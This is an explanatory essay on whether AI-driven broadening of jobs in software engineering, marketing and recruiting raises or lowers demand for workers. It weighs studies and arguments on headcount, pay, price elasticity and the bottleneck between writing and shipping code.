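# Does AI-Driven Broadening of Jobs Raise or Lower Demand for Workers? Software Engineering, Marketing and Recruiting

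## What it means for a job to broaden, and how demand for labour is measured

AI tools let one person do work that companies used to divide among several specialists. A server programmer can also build the user interface, a copywriter can run the whole campaign, and a recruiter can also find candidates and book interviews. Some observers expect employers to want more of these broader workers and to pay them better, while others expect one broad worker to replace two or three narrow ones. A third group thinks either can happen, depending on how closely the tasks in a job are linked.

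A task here means a unit of work, such as writing a test for a program or scheduling an interview. A job combines many tasks, which economists call a bundle. A job broadens when a worker takes on tasks that used to belong to other roles. How broad a job looks depends partly on how finely researchers divide work into tasks. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a study from OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 3,000 activity descriptions into more than 400 standard tasks. They then treated the distinct tasks in each job posting as its bundle. With a coarser grouping, many of the same postings would have looked narrower.

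### The divided roles and the merged ones

Web software work is usually divided between what happens on the company's servers and what appears on the user's screen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes back-end developers as responsible for a website's overall technical construction and front-end developers as responsible for how it looks. Mobile engineers build the versions that run on phones. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, divides the work the same way in its published job descriptions. Its back-end engineers, described in *Backend Engineering*, write mostly Ruby, a programming language for servers, and work alongside separate front-end engineers, designers and product managers. Its front-end engineers, described in *Frontend Engineer Roles*, fix bugs and help improve the component library, the stock of buttons and menus that many pages share. A feature that needs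 both a new database query and a new button therefore passes through at least two people.

A full-stack engineer works on every layer of the product. The role described in GitLab's *Fullstack Engineers* covers both server and browser, and the hiring process gives a fair idea of how much wider it is than a back-end role. Full-stack candidates have one 90-minute technical interview with a back-end engineer and another with a front-end engineer, while back-end candidates have only the first. A merged job need not combine its parts equally, however, and GitLab warns that the volume and complexity of the work lean toward the back end.

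Engineers can also take on more senior work. In *AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills*, the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng writes that as AI takes over more of the coding, developers spend more time on technical architecture and on working out what a product should do, which companies traditionally left to senior engineers. This is job broadening, as is taking on a neighbouring specialism, but employers may value the two differently. A company probably has more reason to pay extra for good judgement about architecture than for the ability to do two things that AI has made easy.

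Marketing departments divide their work more finely still. GitLab's *Marketing Roles* has more than seventy entries, including an illustrator, a campaign manager and an analytics team. GitLab's *Blog Editor* describes a job that includes writing articles, interviewing experts, and proofreading and restructuring other people's copy, which is most of what a copy editor does. Its *Social Media Manager* covers daily monitoring, engagement with the public, and producing posts and artwork. Ng's "full-stack marketer" runs a campaign from the first idea through execution to analysing what worked, with AI supplying drafts, market data and very basic analysis. He adds that even the best models frequently get data analysis wrong. A marketer who takes over the analyst's work therefore also has to check the AI's analysis.

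Recruiting has the clearest division of roles among the three fields. A sourcer looks for people who have not applied and persuades them to talk. GitLab's *Talent Acquisition, Sourcer* sets a target of 150 to 200 approaches a week and six offers a quarter to candidates found this way, or more than 300 messages per offer. A coordinator handles the logistics. The equivalent specialist in GitLab's *Candidate Experience* coordinates interviews, helps with reference checks, prepares the employment contract, and can expect to move up into recruiting or sourcing. A recruiter runs the hiring process. GitLab's *Talent Acquisition, Recruiter* lists this as a separate job family, although its interns help with sourcing, so the roles overlap slightly. A full-cycle recruiter does all of this work, from the first search to the signed offer.

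*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models how companies divide work into jobs as a trade-off between the range of skills that broad jobs demand and the time lost in narrow jobs when work passes to someone who must reconstruct its context.

Merging roles does not by itself reduce headcount. Suppose a sourcer, a coordinator and a recruiter together complete 30 hires a quarter. If all three become full-cycle recruiters who complete ten hires each, the company still employs three people. Headcount falls only if each recruiter can now complete more than ten hires and the company does not want proportionally more hires. Much of the dispute is about whether those two conditions hold.

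### Headcount, skills and pay

People in this debate often use "demand" to mean different things: the number of workers employers want, the mix of skills they look for, or what they will pay. These three can move in different directions.

The optimistic argument relies on the idea of a complement, a task or input that becomes more valuable when another becomes cheaper. If code costs less to write, more projects become worth starting, and someone has to decide which ones to start and how their parts fit together. Ng predicts on this basis that broader roles will bring more demand for skills and higher pay, but this prediction does not cover how many workers will be needed.

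Different measures of demand can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. A company employs three marketers in narrow jobs at $60,000 each. With AI tools, two marketers in broader jobs can do the same work, and the company pays them $75,000 each because few applicants can handle a whole campaign. Pay per person has risen by 25 percent, but headcount has fallen by a third and the payroll has dropped from $180,000 to $150,000. Someone who looked only at salaries or at the wording of the job advertisement would report rising demand and miss the fall in headcount and payroll.

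Something similar happened to accounting clerks when computers took over much of bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, estimate that the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to computers removing the easier tasks from the accounting clerk's job and the harder ones from the inventory clerk's.

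The comparison also shows how AI exposure, a common measure in forecasts of job losses, can mislead. Exposure estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. Both kinds of clerk did much routine work that computers could take over, so a forecaster using only exposure scores would have expected similar outcomes for them. The scores don't account for which tasks remain or how hard they are.

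### What the usual figures capture and miss

Labour demand is how much work employers want to buy at a given wage. Researchers have to infer it from employment, job postings, hours and wages, each of which also reflects how many people are able and willing to do the work.

Employment counts come closest to measuring what most workers care about, whether there is a job, but they depend on occupational categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes front-end and back-end specialists as types of web developer, so the count of web developers would not change if they all became full-stack developers. Counts can also change when no job is gained or lost. As Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Bureau counts programmers, who mostly write code to someone else's specification, separately from software engineers. A programmer who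 takes on design work may therefore move from one count to the other while keeping the same job. They also note that a Federal Reserve study of software employment could not capture self-employment, so an engineer who leaves to start a business can look like a lost job.

Headcounts also respond slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that AI affects employment more through slower hiring than through dismissals. A firm's headcount may barely change in the year after it stops recruiting, and layoff figures don't include the people it would have hired.

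Job postings react faster, and they are the only one of the four measures to show which tasks an employer wants to combine. But a posting records an intention, and the employer may never fill it, may use one advertisement for several hires, or may only be replacing someone who left. The marketing company above might well have advertised for two broad marketers in the same month that it abolished three narrow jobs. The Upwork budgets that Chin and colleagues analyse are sums clients state in advance, and a larger budget may pay for a bigger project at the same hourly rate. They state that their data do not represent the labour market as a whole. Shares of postings need particular care, because an occupation can gain share in a shrinking market while its own postings fall.

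Total hours worked can reveal changes in demand for labour that headcount misses. Suppose the three marketers each worked 40 hours a week and the two who replace them work 48. Headcount falls by a third, but total weekly hours fall by only a fifth, from 120 to 96. Annual pay per marketer rises 25 percent, but over a 50-week year hourly pay rises only about 4 percent, from $30 to $31.25. Hours data do not show whether the work became harder, and salaried staff do not always record their hours.

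Wages show what employers pay for scarce abilities, but average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If three people earn $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000 and the lowest-paid one leaves, the average rises from $60,000 to $65,000. Any tool that mainly displaces junior staff will push up average pay in this way. To tell raises from changes in who is left, researchers need to follow the same workers over time or compare pay for the same job.

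Even together, employment and wages are not enough to determine whether demand for workers rose or fell. Autor and Thompson attribute the decline in accounting clerks mainly to supply, because the work became harder and fewer people were qualified to do it. They concede it is also plausible that the remaining clerks became so productive that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Either explanation would account for the fall in the number of clerks, but only the second involves a limit on employers' demand for bookkeeping.

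### The arithmetic of cheaper work

The economist James Bessen sets out the basic link between productivity and jobs in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). The labour an industry needs equals its output divided by output per worker. In a competitive market, the price of a unit of output equals the wage divided by output per worker. Higher productivity therefore reduces the labour needed for each unit, but it also lowers the price, which brings in more buyers.

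Which effect wins depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose output per worker rises by half and the wage stays put. The price falls to two-thirds of its old level. If the elasticity is constant, purchases grow by a factor of 1.5 to the power of the elasticity. Dividing by the new productivity gives the change in labour:

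change in labour = 1.5^(elasticity − 1)

In the last column of the table, the price falls only half as far, to five-sixths of its old level, because the firm keeps the rest of the saving as profit.

| Price elasticity | Output, full price cut | Labour, full price cut | Labour, half the price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 0.88 |

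With full pass-through, a workforce of 100 shrinks to 82, stays at 100 or grows to 122, depending on whether the elasticity is below, equal to or above one. If prices fall by only half as much, the workforce shrinks in all three cases, and the elasticity would have to exceed about 2.2 for employment to grow. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumption of full pass-through, which is hard to apply to in-house marketers and recruiters because their employer doesn't sell campaigns or hires. For them, the relevant elasticity is how many more campaigns the employer would run, or how many more people it would recruit, if each cost a third less.

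The formula also assumes that every unit of output still needs some human labour. Bessen says that once a machine replaces people completely, demand for the product no longer helps them. He argues that this has been rare, finding that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, disappeared mostly because of automation. But that record covers technologies much less general than current AI, so it is weaker evidence for the next decade than for the past. For software, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people buy much more of it when it gets cheaper and that AI cannot replace the engineers who make it. If the second claim is wrong, a high price elasticity would not protect those engineers' jobs.

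The elasticity also changes over time. American cotton mills raised output per worker nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew rapidly. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, by which time people had about as much cloth as they wanted at any price. For steel, it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982. An industry can therefore add workers for decades as it automates and then start cutting them, even if the kind of technology stays the same.

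The formula treats labour as a single quantity, so a factor of 1.22 could mean 22 percent more engineers at every level, or many more senior engineers and fewer beginners.

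## The view that broader jobs raise demand for skilled workers

Optimists about broader jobs expect demand to grow mainly for the kind of work senior people do. Andrew Ng makes this case in *AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills*, an undated letter from DeepLearning.AI, the online education company he founded. He argues that as code gets cheaper, companies want more of the work that complements it, which is architecture and product scoping (deciding what a product should do). Developers move into this work as AI takes over their coding, so Ng expects their pay and the demand for their skills to rise.

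He also argues that the new work should pay better. In many jobs, people gain seniority by fitting together separate streams of work, such as front-end, back-end and data engineering. He calls this managing integration complexity. AI tends to take over the parts of a job whose results are easiest to verify, which leaves more time for integration. A developer with AI tools can therefore start earlier on work that companies already reward.

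Ng is "confident" that demand for broad AI engineering skills will rise, but only "cautiously optimistic" about other fields, and in marketing he reports early signs. He gives no figures, so his argument rests on economic reasoning and what he has seen in companies. He made a similar observation on 17 April in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch (2026), writing that some great engineers are now partly product managers, designers and sometimes marketers.

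Ng also makes an exception for some careers in which people advance by specialising, like the doctor who becomes an expert in a single condition or the finance analyst who moves into auditing cross-border deals. He expects demand for human skill to grow in many of these specialties but not all, depending on how quickly AI improves at each one. AI's abilities are uneven, and a narrow specialist has few other skills to rely on if AI becomes good at their specialty. The exception probably covers a fair part of software too, since database and security engineers often advance by specialising.

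### More workers, or fewer and better paid

If good architectural judgement becomes more valuable, employers may hire more people who have it or raise the pay of those they already employ. Which they do depends largely on how many developers can learn the work. The more who can, the more employment in these roles grows and the less pay rises. Ng expects both demand and pay to rise, which is possible, but AI that makes broad roles easier to fill also makes the people who can fill them less scarce.

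For now, such people do seem scarce. The engineer Marc Brooker (2026), much like Ng, describes experienced engineers' work as spanning customers, economics, people and technology, and says neglecting any of these is the most common reason he sees for engineers' careers stalling. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reports a similar worry at a retreat held by the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Participants were most concerned about mid-level engineers hired during the decade-long boom, who make up most of the industry and may lack the fundamentals. They called retraining this group "genuinely difficult" and said no organisation had worked out how to do it. These are practitioners' impressions, but they suggest large rewards for a minority and a harder time for many mid-level engineers.

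Changes in team structure can also raise or lower demand for workers. According to gu-log's *Andrew Ng Says Engineers Should Be PMs, Meta Drops Open Weights* (2026), a summary of the April letter, large companies traditionally had one product manager for every eight engineers, but began to use fewer engineers per product manager once faster coding made deciding what to build the bottleneck. If a team of nine wants to move from eight engineers per product manager to two, it can hire three more product managers and grow to twelve people, have two of its engineers become product managers and stay at nine, or dismiss six engineers and shrink to three. Ng's optimism about skills is compatible with all three, and his April letter praises small teams for their speed.

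### Deciding, executing and delivering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed argument about software in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in June 2026. They divide the work into three layers: deciding what to build (framing the problem, specifying and planning), executing (designing and writing the program), and delivering (testing it, fitting it into the rest of the system, maintaining it and taking responsibility for the result). An engineer may switch between the layers many times a day. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has shrunk the execution layer and left the other two largely unchanged, partly because deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its environment.

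Narayanan and Kapoor say that writing code was never the bottleneck, and cite a 2019 paper whose survey of earlier studies put coding at anywhere from 9 to 61 percent of developers' time. That range is too wide to support the claim. If coding took no time at all and developers spent the hours saved on their other tasks in the usual proportions, output would rise by about 10 percent at the low end of the range and to about 2.6 times its current level at the high end. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that even instant, perfect execution would change little from here, which is plausible for developers at the low end but much less so for those at the high end.

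Other practitioners agree about what delays projects. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes teams that produce much more code but deliver no sooner, because product decisions, design reviews, quality checks, compliance and release procedures still take as long as before. But engineers do only some of this work, so if compliance is delaying a product, the company may want another compliance officer.

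AI also creates work for the engineers who supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish "vibe coding", in which the user tells an AI agent what to build and does not read the code, from "agentic engineering", in which a professional directs the agent and takes responsibility for its work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in the title of their paper, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, in which the developers kept only 44 percent of the agents' code in the work they saved. Vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes written by humans alone. The developers had volunteered to share their sessions, so these figures may not be typical.

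### Eight times the code, 30 percent more releases

The strongest evidence for the argument comes from GitHub, the main website where developers store and share code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on their use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 might have used it privately.

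They then measured output at successive stages. Developers save related changes as a commit, ask colleagues to accept them through a pull request, and package a project as a numbered release. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while a supervised agent edits whole files while the developer watches. The last column combines the gains from autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that work alone.

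| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Narayanan and Kapoor report an eightfold increase in code and 30 percent more releases, but these figures describe different sets of tools. Supervised agents gave about eight times the code and 20 percent more releases, while all the tools together gave 17 times the code and 30 percent more releases. When paired correctly, the figures still show at least as wide a gap between code and releases.

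The release figures are the least certain in the table. Demirer and colleagues could include only developers who had made a release in the eleven weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of roughly 17,000 Claude Code users. Releases rose 29 percent among those users but barely rose among users of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. The count also doesn't reflect how much each release contains, and many web companies update products continuously without numbered releases. Lines of code can overstate output, since AI tends to write at length.

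To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining what arrives from the stage before with further effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor A and nothing else changes, their formula for the next stage is:

growth at the next stage = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

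Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. From that figure, the formula gives 1.55 times as many edited files, close to the measured 1.51. Applying the formula four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10. Even an unlimited supply of code would give only about 1.09 times as many releases. By this estimate, the autocomplete of 2022 had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster code-writing alone could produce.

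Supervised agents nevertheless raised releases by 20 percent, about twice the formula's maximum. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping at later stages, such as by summarising changes for a reviewer. They say the bottleneck is moving further along the chain and think the gap between code and releases may narrow. This complicates the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the study as evidence that the outer layers hold firm.

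The results do not settle whether people are a lasting bottleneck or companies were just slow to adjust. Releases increased gradually after adoption, as they would if they lagged behind the code. The formula also holds human effort at every stage fixed, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. A company with a year or two to reorganise could move people from writing code to reviewing it, and its releases might then rise much more.

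Over a longer period, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers at one company for 28 months, which included a company-wide AI mandate and ended with AI tools writing most of their code. Review still lagged behind. That counts against the idea that the lag disappears once people get used to the tools, although AI was writing most of the code only towards the end. However, *ai is not normal technology*, an earlier critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider views, compares AI with search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. If companies reorganise at that speed, thirty weeks of data would be weak evidence of where the bottleneck will be in 2030.

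### Whether deciding and checking stay human

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for advances in AI and accept that people will delegate more and more decisions to it. But they argue that once every company can delegate a decision, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people apply their judgement to harder questions, and software keeps growing more complex. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

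The argument explains why some human judgement would stay valuable, but not how many people would be needed to exercise it. Fewer might be enough, just as one crane operator replaces many people carrying bricks. The harder questions might require every engineer now employed, or only a small group near the top of each company. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a second essay will cover which engineers gain and which lose, and that individual careers may be rocky even if overall demand is healthy.

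AI already does part of the checking. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, with both AI and human reviewers. Conversations in which people reviewed human-written code led to related changes more often than those involving AI agents, so human review still seemed to have more effect. But *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reports that developers accepted 83.8 percent of one group of agent-written pull requests, more than half of those without further changes. It also cites a separate study of refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), in which agents often made small, local changes, such as renaming variables, and made fewer high-level architectural changes than human developers. For refactoring at least, that fits Ng's view that people's time will go to architecture.

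Much of this evidence is already old. The agent users in Demirer and colleagues' study adopted their tools in 2025. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits rose sharply once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and developers have had stronger models since. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called his general framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

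Accountability may protect jobs more firmly than the limits of AI's ability do, because a company can be liable for its software however good the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor say that society can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy, and that liability law and industry regulation already do much of this. But they also describe software as a field with very few regulatory barriers, in arguing that most other professions are even better protected. Both claims can be true, since medical software has strict rules and an internal sales dashboard has almost none, but then accountability protects only part of the profession.

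Published responses have been mostly favorable. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) calls the essay excellent and says the difference between programming and software engineering is a concrete example of how human abilities differ from AI's. But one reader warned in the comments that junior engineers learn to decide and deliver by doing the execution work that AI is taking over, so there may not be enough senior engineers in five years. That shortage would raise pay for engineers who already have the experience, while others would have fewer ways to gain it.

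People outside the profession may also build software themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, noting that people expected the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL to open programming to everyone, but judgement turned out to be the barrier. *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, also describes judgement as scarce, but has non-engineers do most of the building while experts decide what is safe to use. Engineers could still have plenty of work. Scientific American reports that some already help colleagues whose vibe-coded programs are incomplete. It is unclear how much of this work employers will pay for, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that today's engineers may not be the ones who adapt best to the new roles.

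### Elastic demand and the example of cloth

The number of engineers could grow even as each becomes more productive, if people buy enough extra software. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast software with food. People can eat only so many calories, so farm employment collapsed as machines spread, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. Narayanan and Kapoor see no sign of a limit to the growth in software, and they expect much of it to happen at companies outside the software industry, which already employ most software engineers.

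Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, reaches a similar conclusion from US data, in which software output has grown faster than output per developer. This is good evidence that demand for software has grown, but weaker evidence that it responds strongly to price. Companies might also have bought more software because of smartphones, cloud computing or rising incomes. If so, a further fall in price would bring in fewer new buyers than past growth would imply.

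Demand can also stop growing, as it eventually did for cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century, Bessen writes, "closets were full". Manufacturers had also already found many uses for textiles beyond clothing, so lower prices no longer raised sales much, and further automation cut jobs. He thinks the same could happen to software if people stopped wanting new or better products, but he does not expect it soon. Weaving jobs grew for generations before they declined, so a long record of rising employment is poor evidence that the rise will continue.

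Consumer apps may be closer to that point than the rest of the industry. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together collected roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while companies still have many processes that software could take over. Their argument is reasonable, but the app-store data cannot confirm it because they do not cover business software.

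Counts of code do not help much either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that commit counts do not show how much more usable software resulted.

The two parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also work against each other. If human work limits how much software a team can finish, software does not become much cheaper, so demand grows little even if it is elastic. The 1.3-fold rise in releases can stand in for the gain in output per developer. If wages hold steady and buyers receive the whole saving, as assumed before, employment then grows by 14 percent with an elasticity of 1.5 and falls by 12 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. If finished software had instead risen 17-fold, as lines of code did, the number of developers would be about four times as large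 with the higher elasticity and about a quarter as large with the lower one.

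## The view that broader jobs mean fewer workers

Broader jobs could reduce the need for specialists even if, as optimists argue, judgement becomes more valuable and buyers want more software. This might happen in three ways. The first is merging, where one person takes over several jobs and the work of coordinating them disappears. The second is easier entry, where AI lowers the expertise a job requires, so more people can do it and scarcity no longer keeps its pay high. The third is absorption, where people outside a profession do its work themselves and employers never hire the specialist.

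The mechanisms have different effects on specialists, if nothing else changes:

| Mechanism | Specialist jobs | Specialists' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Fall | Rises if few people can cover the whole job |
| Easier entry | Rise | Falls |
| Absorption | Fall | Probably falls, except for the hardest work |

Merging jobs tends to reduce the number of workers and raise their pay, while easier entry tends to do the reverse. Falling pay is therefore poor evidence that employers are merging jobs, and easier entry alone doesn't justify a forecast of fewer workers on lower pay.

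### One person in several posts

Companies accept the time lost in hand-offs because specialists are faster and better at a narrow range of tasks. If AI supplies much of the specialist's knowledge, dividing the work brings less benefit, while coordination takes as much time as before. A company may then do better by giving the whole job to one person, which also removes the need for some project managers and meetings. If this argument from despecialisation is right, companies will employ fewer workers and pay each of them more, but a smaller share of the value will go to labour.

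An invented example shows how much coordination time matters. Four specialists each work 40 hours a week and spend ten on meetings and hand-offs, which leaves 120 hours for the product. Two workers with broader jobs who each spend only four hours on coordination have 72 hours for the product. They can match the specialists' output if AI makes each of those hours about 1.7 times as productive. If they still spent ten hours each on coordination, AI would have to double their hourly productivity.

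Suppose the product brings in $800,000 a year and the four specialists earn $100,000 each, half of the total. The company replaces them with two broad workers who earn $140,000 each, which cuts the payroll to $280,000, or 35 percent of revenue. Labour's share falls because output per worker doubles while pay per worker rises by only 40 percent. Part of the $120,000 saved goes to AI subscriptions, and the owners keep the rest unless competition forces them to cut prices.

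The example assumes the company wants no more output than before. If it had a second product worth building, it could keep all four people and split them into two teams of two.

Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, had about 18,200 employees in July 2025 and announced 3,000 job cuts the following May, focused on "coordination-heavy" roles such as project management. Its chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, told analysts that "none of it had to do with AI" and that too many layers of management had slowed the company down (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Intuit's finance chief told Fortune (2026) that coordination work was valuable but increasingly redundant in a flatter organisation. This supports the idea that companies can manage with fewer coordinators, but it does not show specialists taking over each other's work, which is the other half of the merging argument.

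### More people able to do the job

Autor and Thompson give the most developed account of easier entry. Their comparison of accounting and inventory clerks rests on two assumptions. The first is that anyone with the expertise to do a hard task can also do the easier ones. The second is that each worker must do all of the job's tasks that have not been automated, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the job.

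If a machine takes over the hardest task in a job, less expert workers qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over only easy tasks, no one new qualifies, but each expert can spend more time on expert work and produce more. In the model, pay then rises because the required expertise is scarcer relative to demand, and employment falls relative to other occupations as the job's average expertise increases.

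To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 American occupations from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each task description were, reasoning that expert work has its own vocabulary. Proofreaders lost mostly inexpert tasks and their work became more expert, while dispatchers lost expert tasks and their work became less expert. Across all 303 occupations, with the number of tasks held constant, a rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 2 percent higher pay and 5 percent lower employment.

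Their results on the number of tasks are more relevant to job broadening, and they support the optimists. With expertise held constant, an occupation whose set of tasks grew by 10 percent had about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent higher employment. But growing occupations may attract new tasks, in which case the growth caused the broadening. When Autor and Thompson separated tasks added from tasks removed, the estimated effect of added tasks on employment was too imprecise to rule out zero. The net effect is also unclear when a task moves from one occupation to another. If back-end engineers take over front-end work, front-end engineers lose tasks, and occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

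Employment of telephone operators and three kinds of machine operator fell dramatically. Autor and Thompson attribute these declines to automation and international trade. They acknowledge that these cases run counter to their model, in which every job keeps some tasks that only people can do.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, extend the approach to current AI. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, first without AI and then with an AI assistant. With the assistant, the share of tasks in the second-highest of five expertise categories fell from 30 to 8 percent, and the share in the lowest rose from 6 to 23 percent. They then removed the 21 percent of tasks that GPT-5.2 rated at least 80 percent automatable and averaged the ratings of the rest to get a new entry requirement for each occupation.

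They then estimated that the share of the workforce qualified for the average occupation would grow by 11 percentage points. An occupation's exposure to AI was a poor predictor of this growth. Aerospace engineers and university teaching assistants have similar shares of exposed tasks, but the qualified share grew by almost 30 points for teaching assistants and hardly at all for aerospace engineers. AI could take over some of the teaching assistants' harder work, such as grading, but mainly the engineers' easier work, such as record-keeping. Also, few workers are just below the level of expertise that aerospace engineering requires.

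To see where people would move, Hosseini and Lichtinger built a second model based on the time needed to retrain from one occupation to another. AI cut the average retraining time from 1.15 to 0.89 years. The table shows the long-run effects of this change alone, with no gain in productivity. Multiplying employment by pay gives the change in payroll.

| Occupation group | Employment | Pay | Payroll |
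|---|---|---|---|
| Computer occupations | +40% | −6.7% | +31% |
| Marketing and sales managers | +64% | −9.9% | +48% |
| Lawyers, judges and related | +136% | −17.2% | +95% |
| Material moving | −23% | +5.3% | −19% |

In the model, more people work in computing and marketing management, and they earn less than before. The adjustment is slow. About half of the fall in wage inequality between occupations happens within five years, and 80 percent within nine. Everyone in the model has a job, so the new workers come from other occupations. The model can therefore show which occupations grow and how their pay changes, but not whether AI reduces employment overall.

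The size of the pay cuts depends on how readily buyers switch to an occupation's output when it gets cheaper. Hosseini and Lichtinger set this elasticity, σ, at 5, so a small pay cut creates work for many newcomers. With σ at 1.5, employers would hire 40 percent more computer workers only if pay fell by about 20 percent, and the payroll would rise by about 12 percent, compared with 31 percent when σ is 5. Fewer people would probably move into computing at that wage.

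Productivity gains push pay the other way. For small changes, Hosseini and Lichtinger give a formula that amounts to:

change in pay ≈ [(σ − 1) × productivity gain − growth in available workers] ÷ (σ + ε)

Growth in available workers is the number of newly qualified people who would choose the job, as a share of those already in it, and ε measures how strongly higher pay attracts workers. With σ at 5, pay falls only if the number of available workers grows more than four times as much as productivity, but with σ at 1.5, pay falls if that number grows more than half as much as productivity. In the paper's main model, which includes both effects, the productivity effect outweighs the effect of more available workers, and wage inequality between occupations rises. That conclusion would be less secure with a lower σ.

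The estimates also rest on an AI model's judgement of what AI makes easier, which Hosseini and Lichtinger say is hard to validate. A larger problem in applying the estimates to job broadening is that they hold the tasks in each job fixed. If a back-end engineer also has to build interfaces, each task may become easier while the job as a whole remains hard to enter. Their main measure averages the tasks, so adding an easy one would lower the measured barrier even though the extra work would not make anyone better qualified.

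Job advertisements provide some evidence from employers. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release. Wages fell where AI could do a job's specialised tasks, as with junior software engineers, and rose where it took over routine ones, as with human resources specialists freed from paperwork. This matches the theory on pay. But postings fell by 6.1 percent on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI, so any gain in jobs from easier entry was too small to prevent an overall decline in postings.

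### Doing without the specialist

A lawyer who wanted a program for sorting contracts used to have to hire a software engineer or buy the closest existing product. With AI, the lawyer may be able to build the program. Likewise, a shop owner can plan an advertising campaign without a marketer, and a manager can search for candidates without a recruiter. Employers do not lay anyone off or advertise a job in these cases, so the lost work would not show up in layoff figures or job postings.

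Absorption can move work between occupations as well as reduce it. Suppose 100 shop owners each used to buy 100 hours of work a year from freelance marketers, and now use AI to do the same work themselves in 40 hours. The marketers lose 10,000 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs. The owners spend 4,000 hours on marketing, but official statistics still classify them as shop owners. If another 100 owners who had never paid a marketer start running similar campaigns, the amount of marketing doubles but the marketers lose no more work. The number of AI-made campaigns or programs is therefore not a measure of how many specialists they replaced.

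The strongest version of the argument for software is that people will make more programs than ever and spend more time making them, but most of these people will not be software engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this possibility in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* and "bet against it". FORTRAN let scientists write programs in near-mathematical notation, COBOL used English-like commands for business programs, and SQL used them for database queries. Each raised hopes that people would no longer need professional programmers, but the profession kept growing. Narayanan and Kapoor think the barrier to doing without programmers was the need for judgement and accountability, rather than difficult notation.

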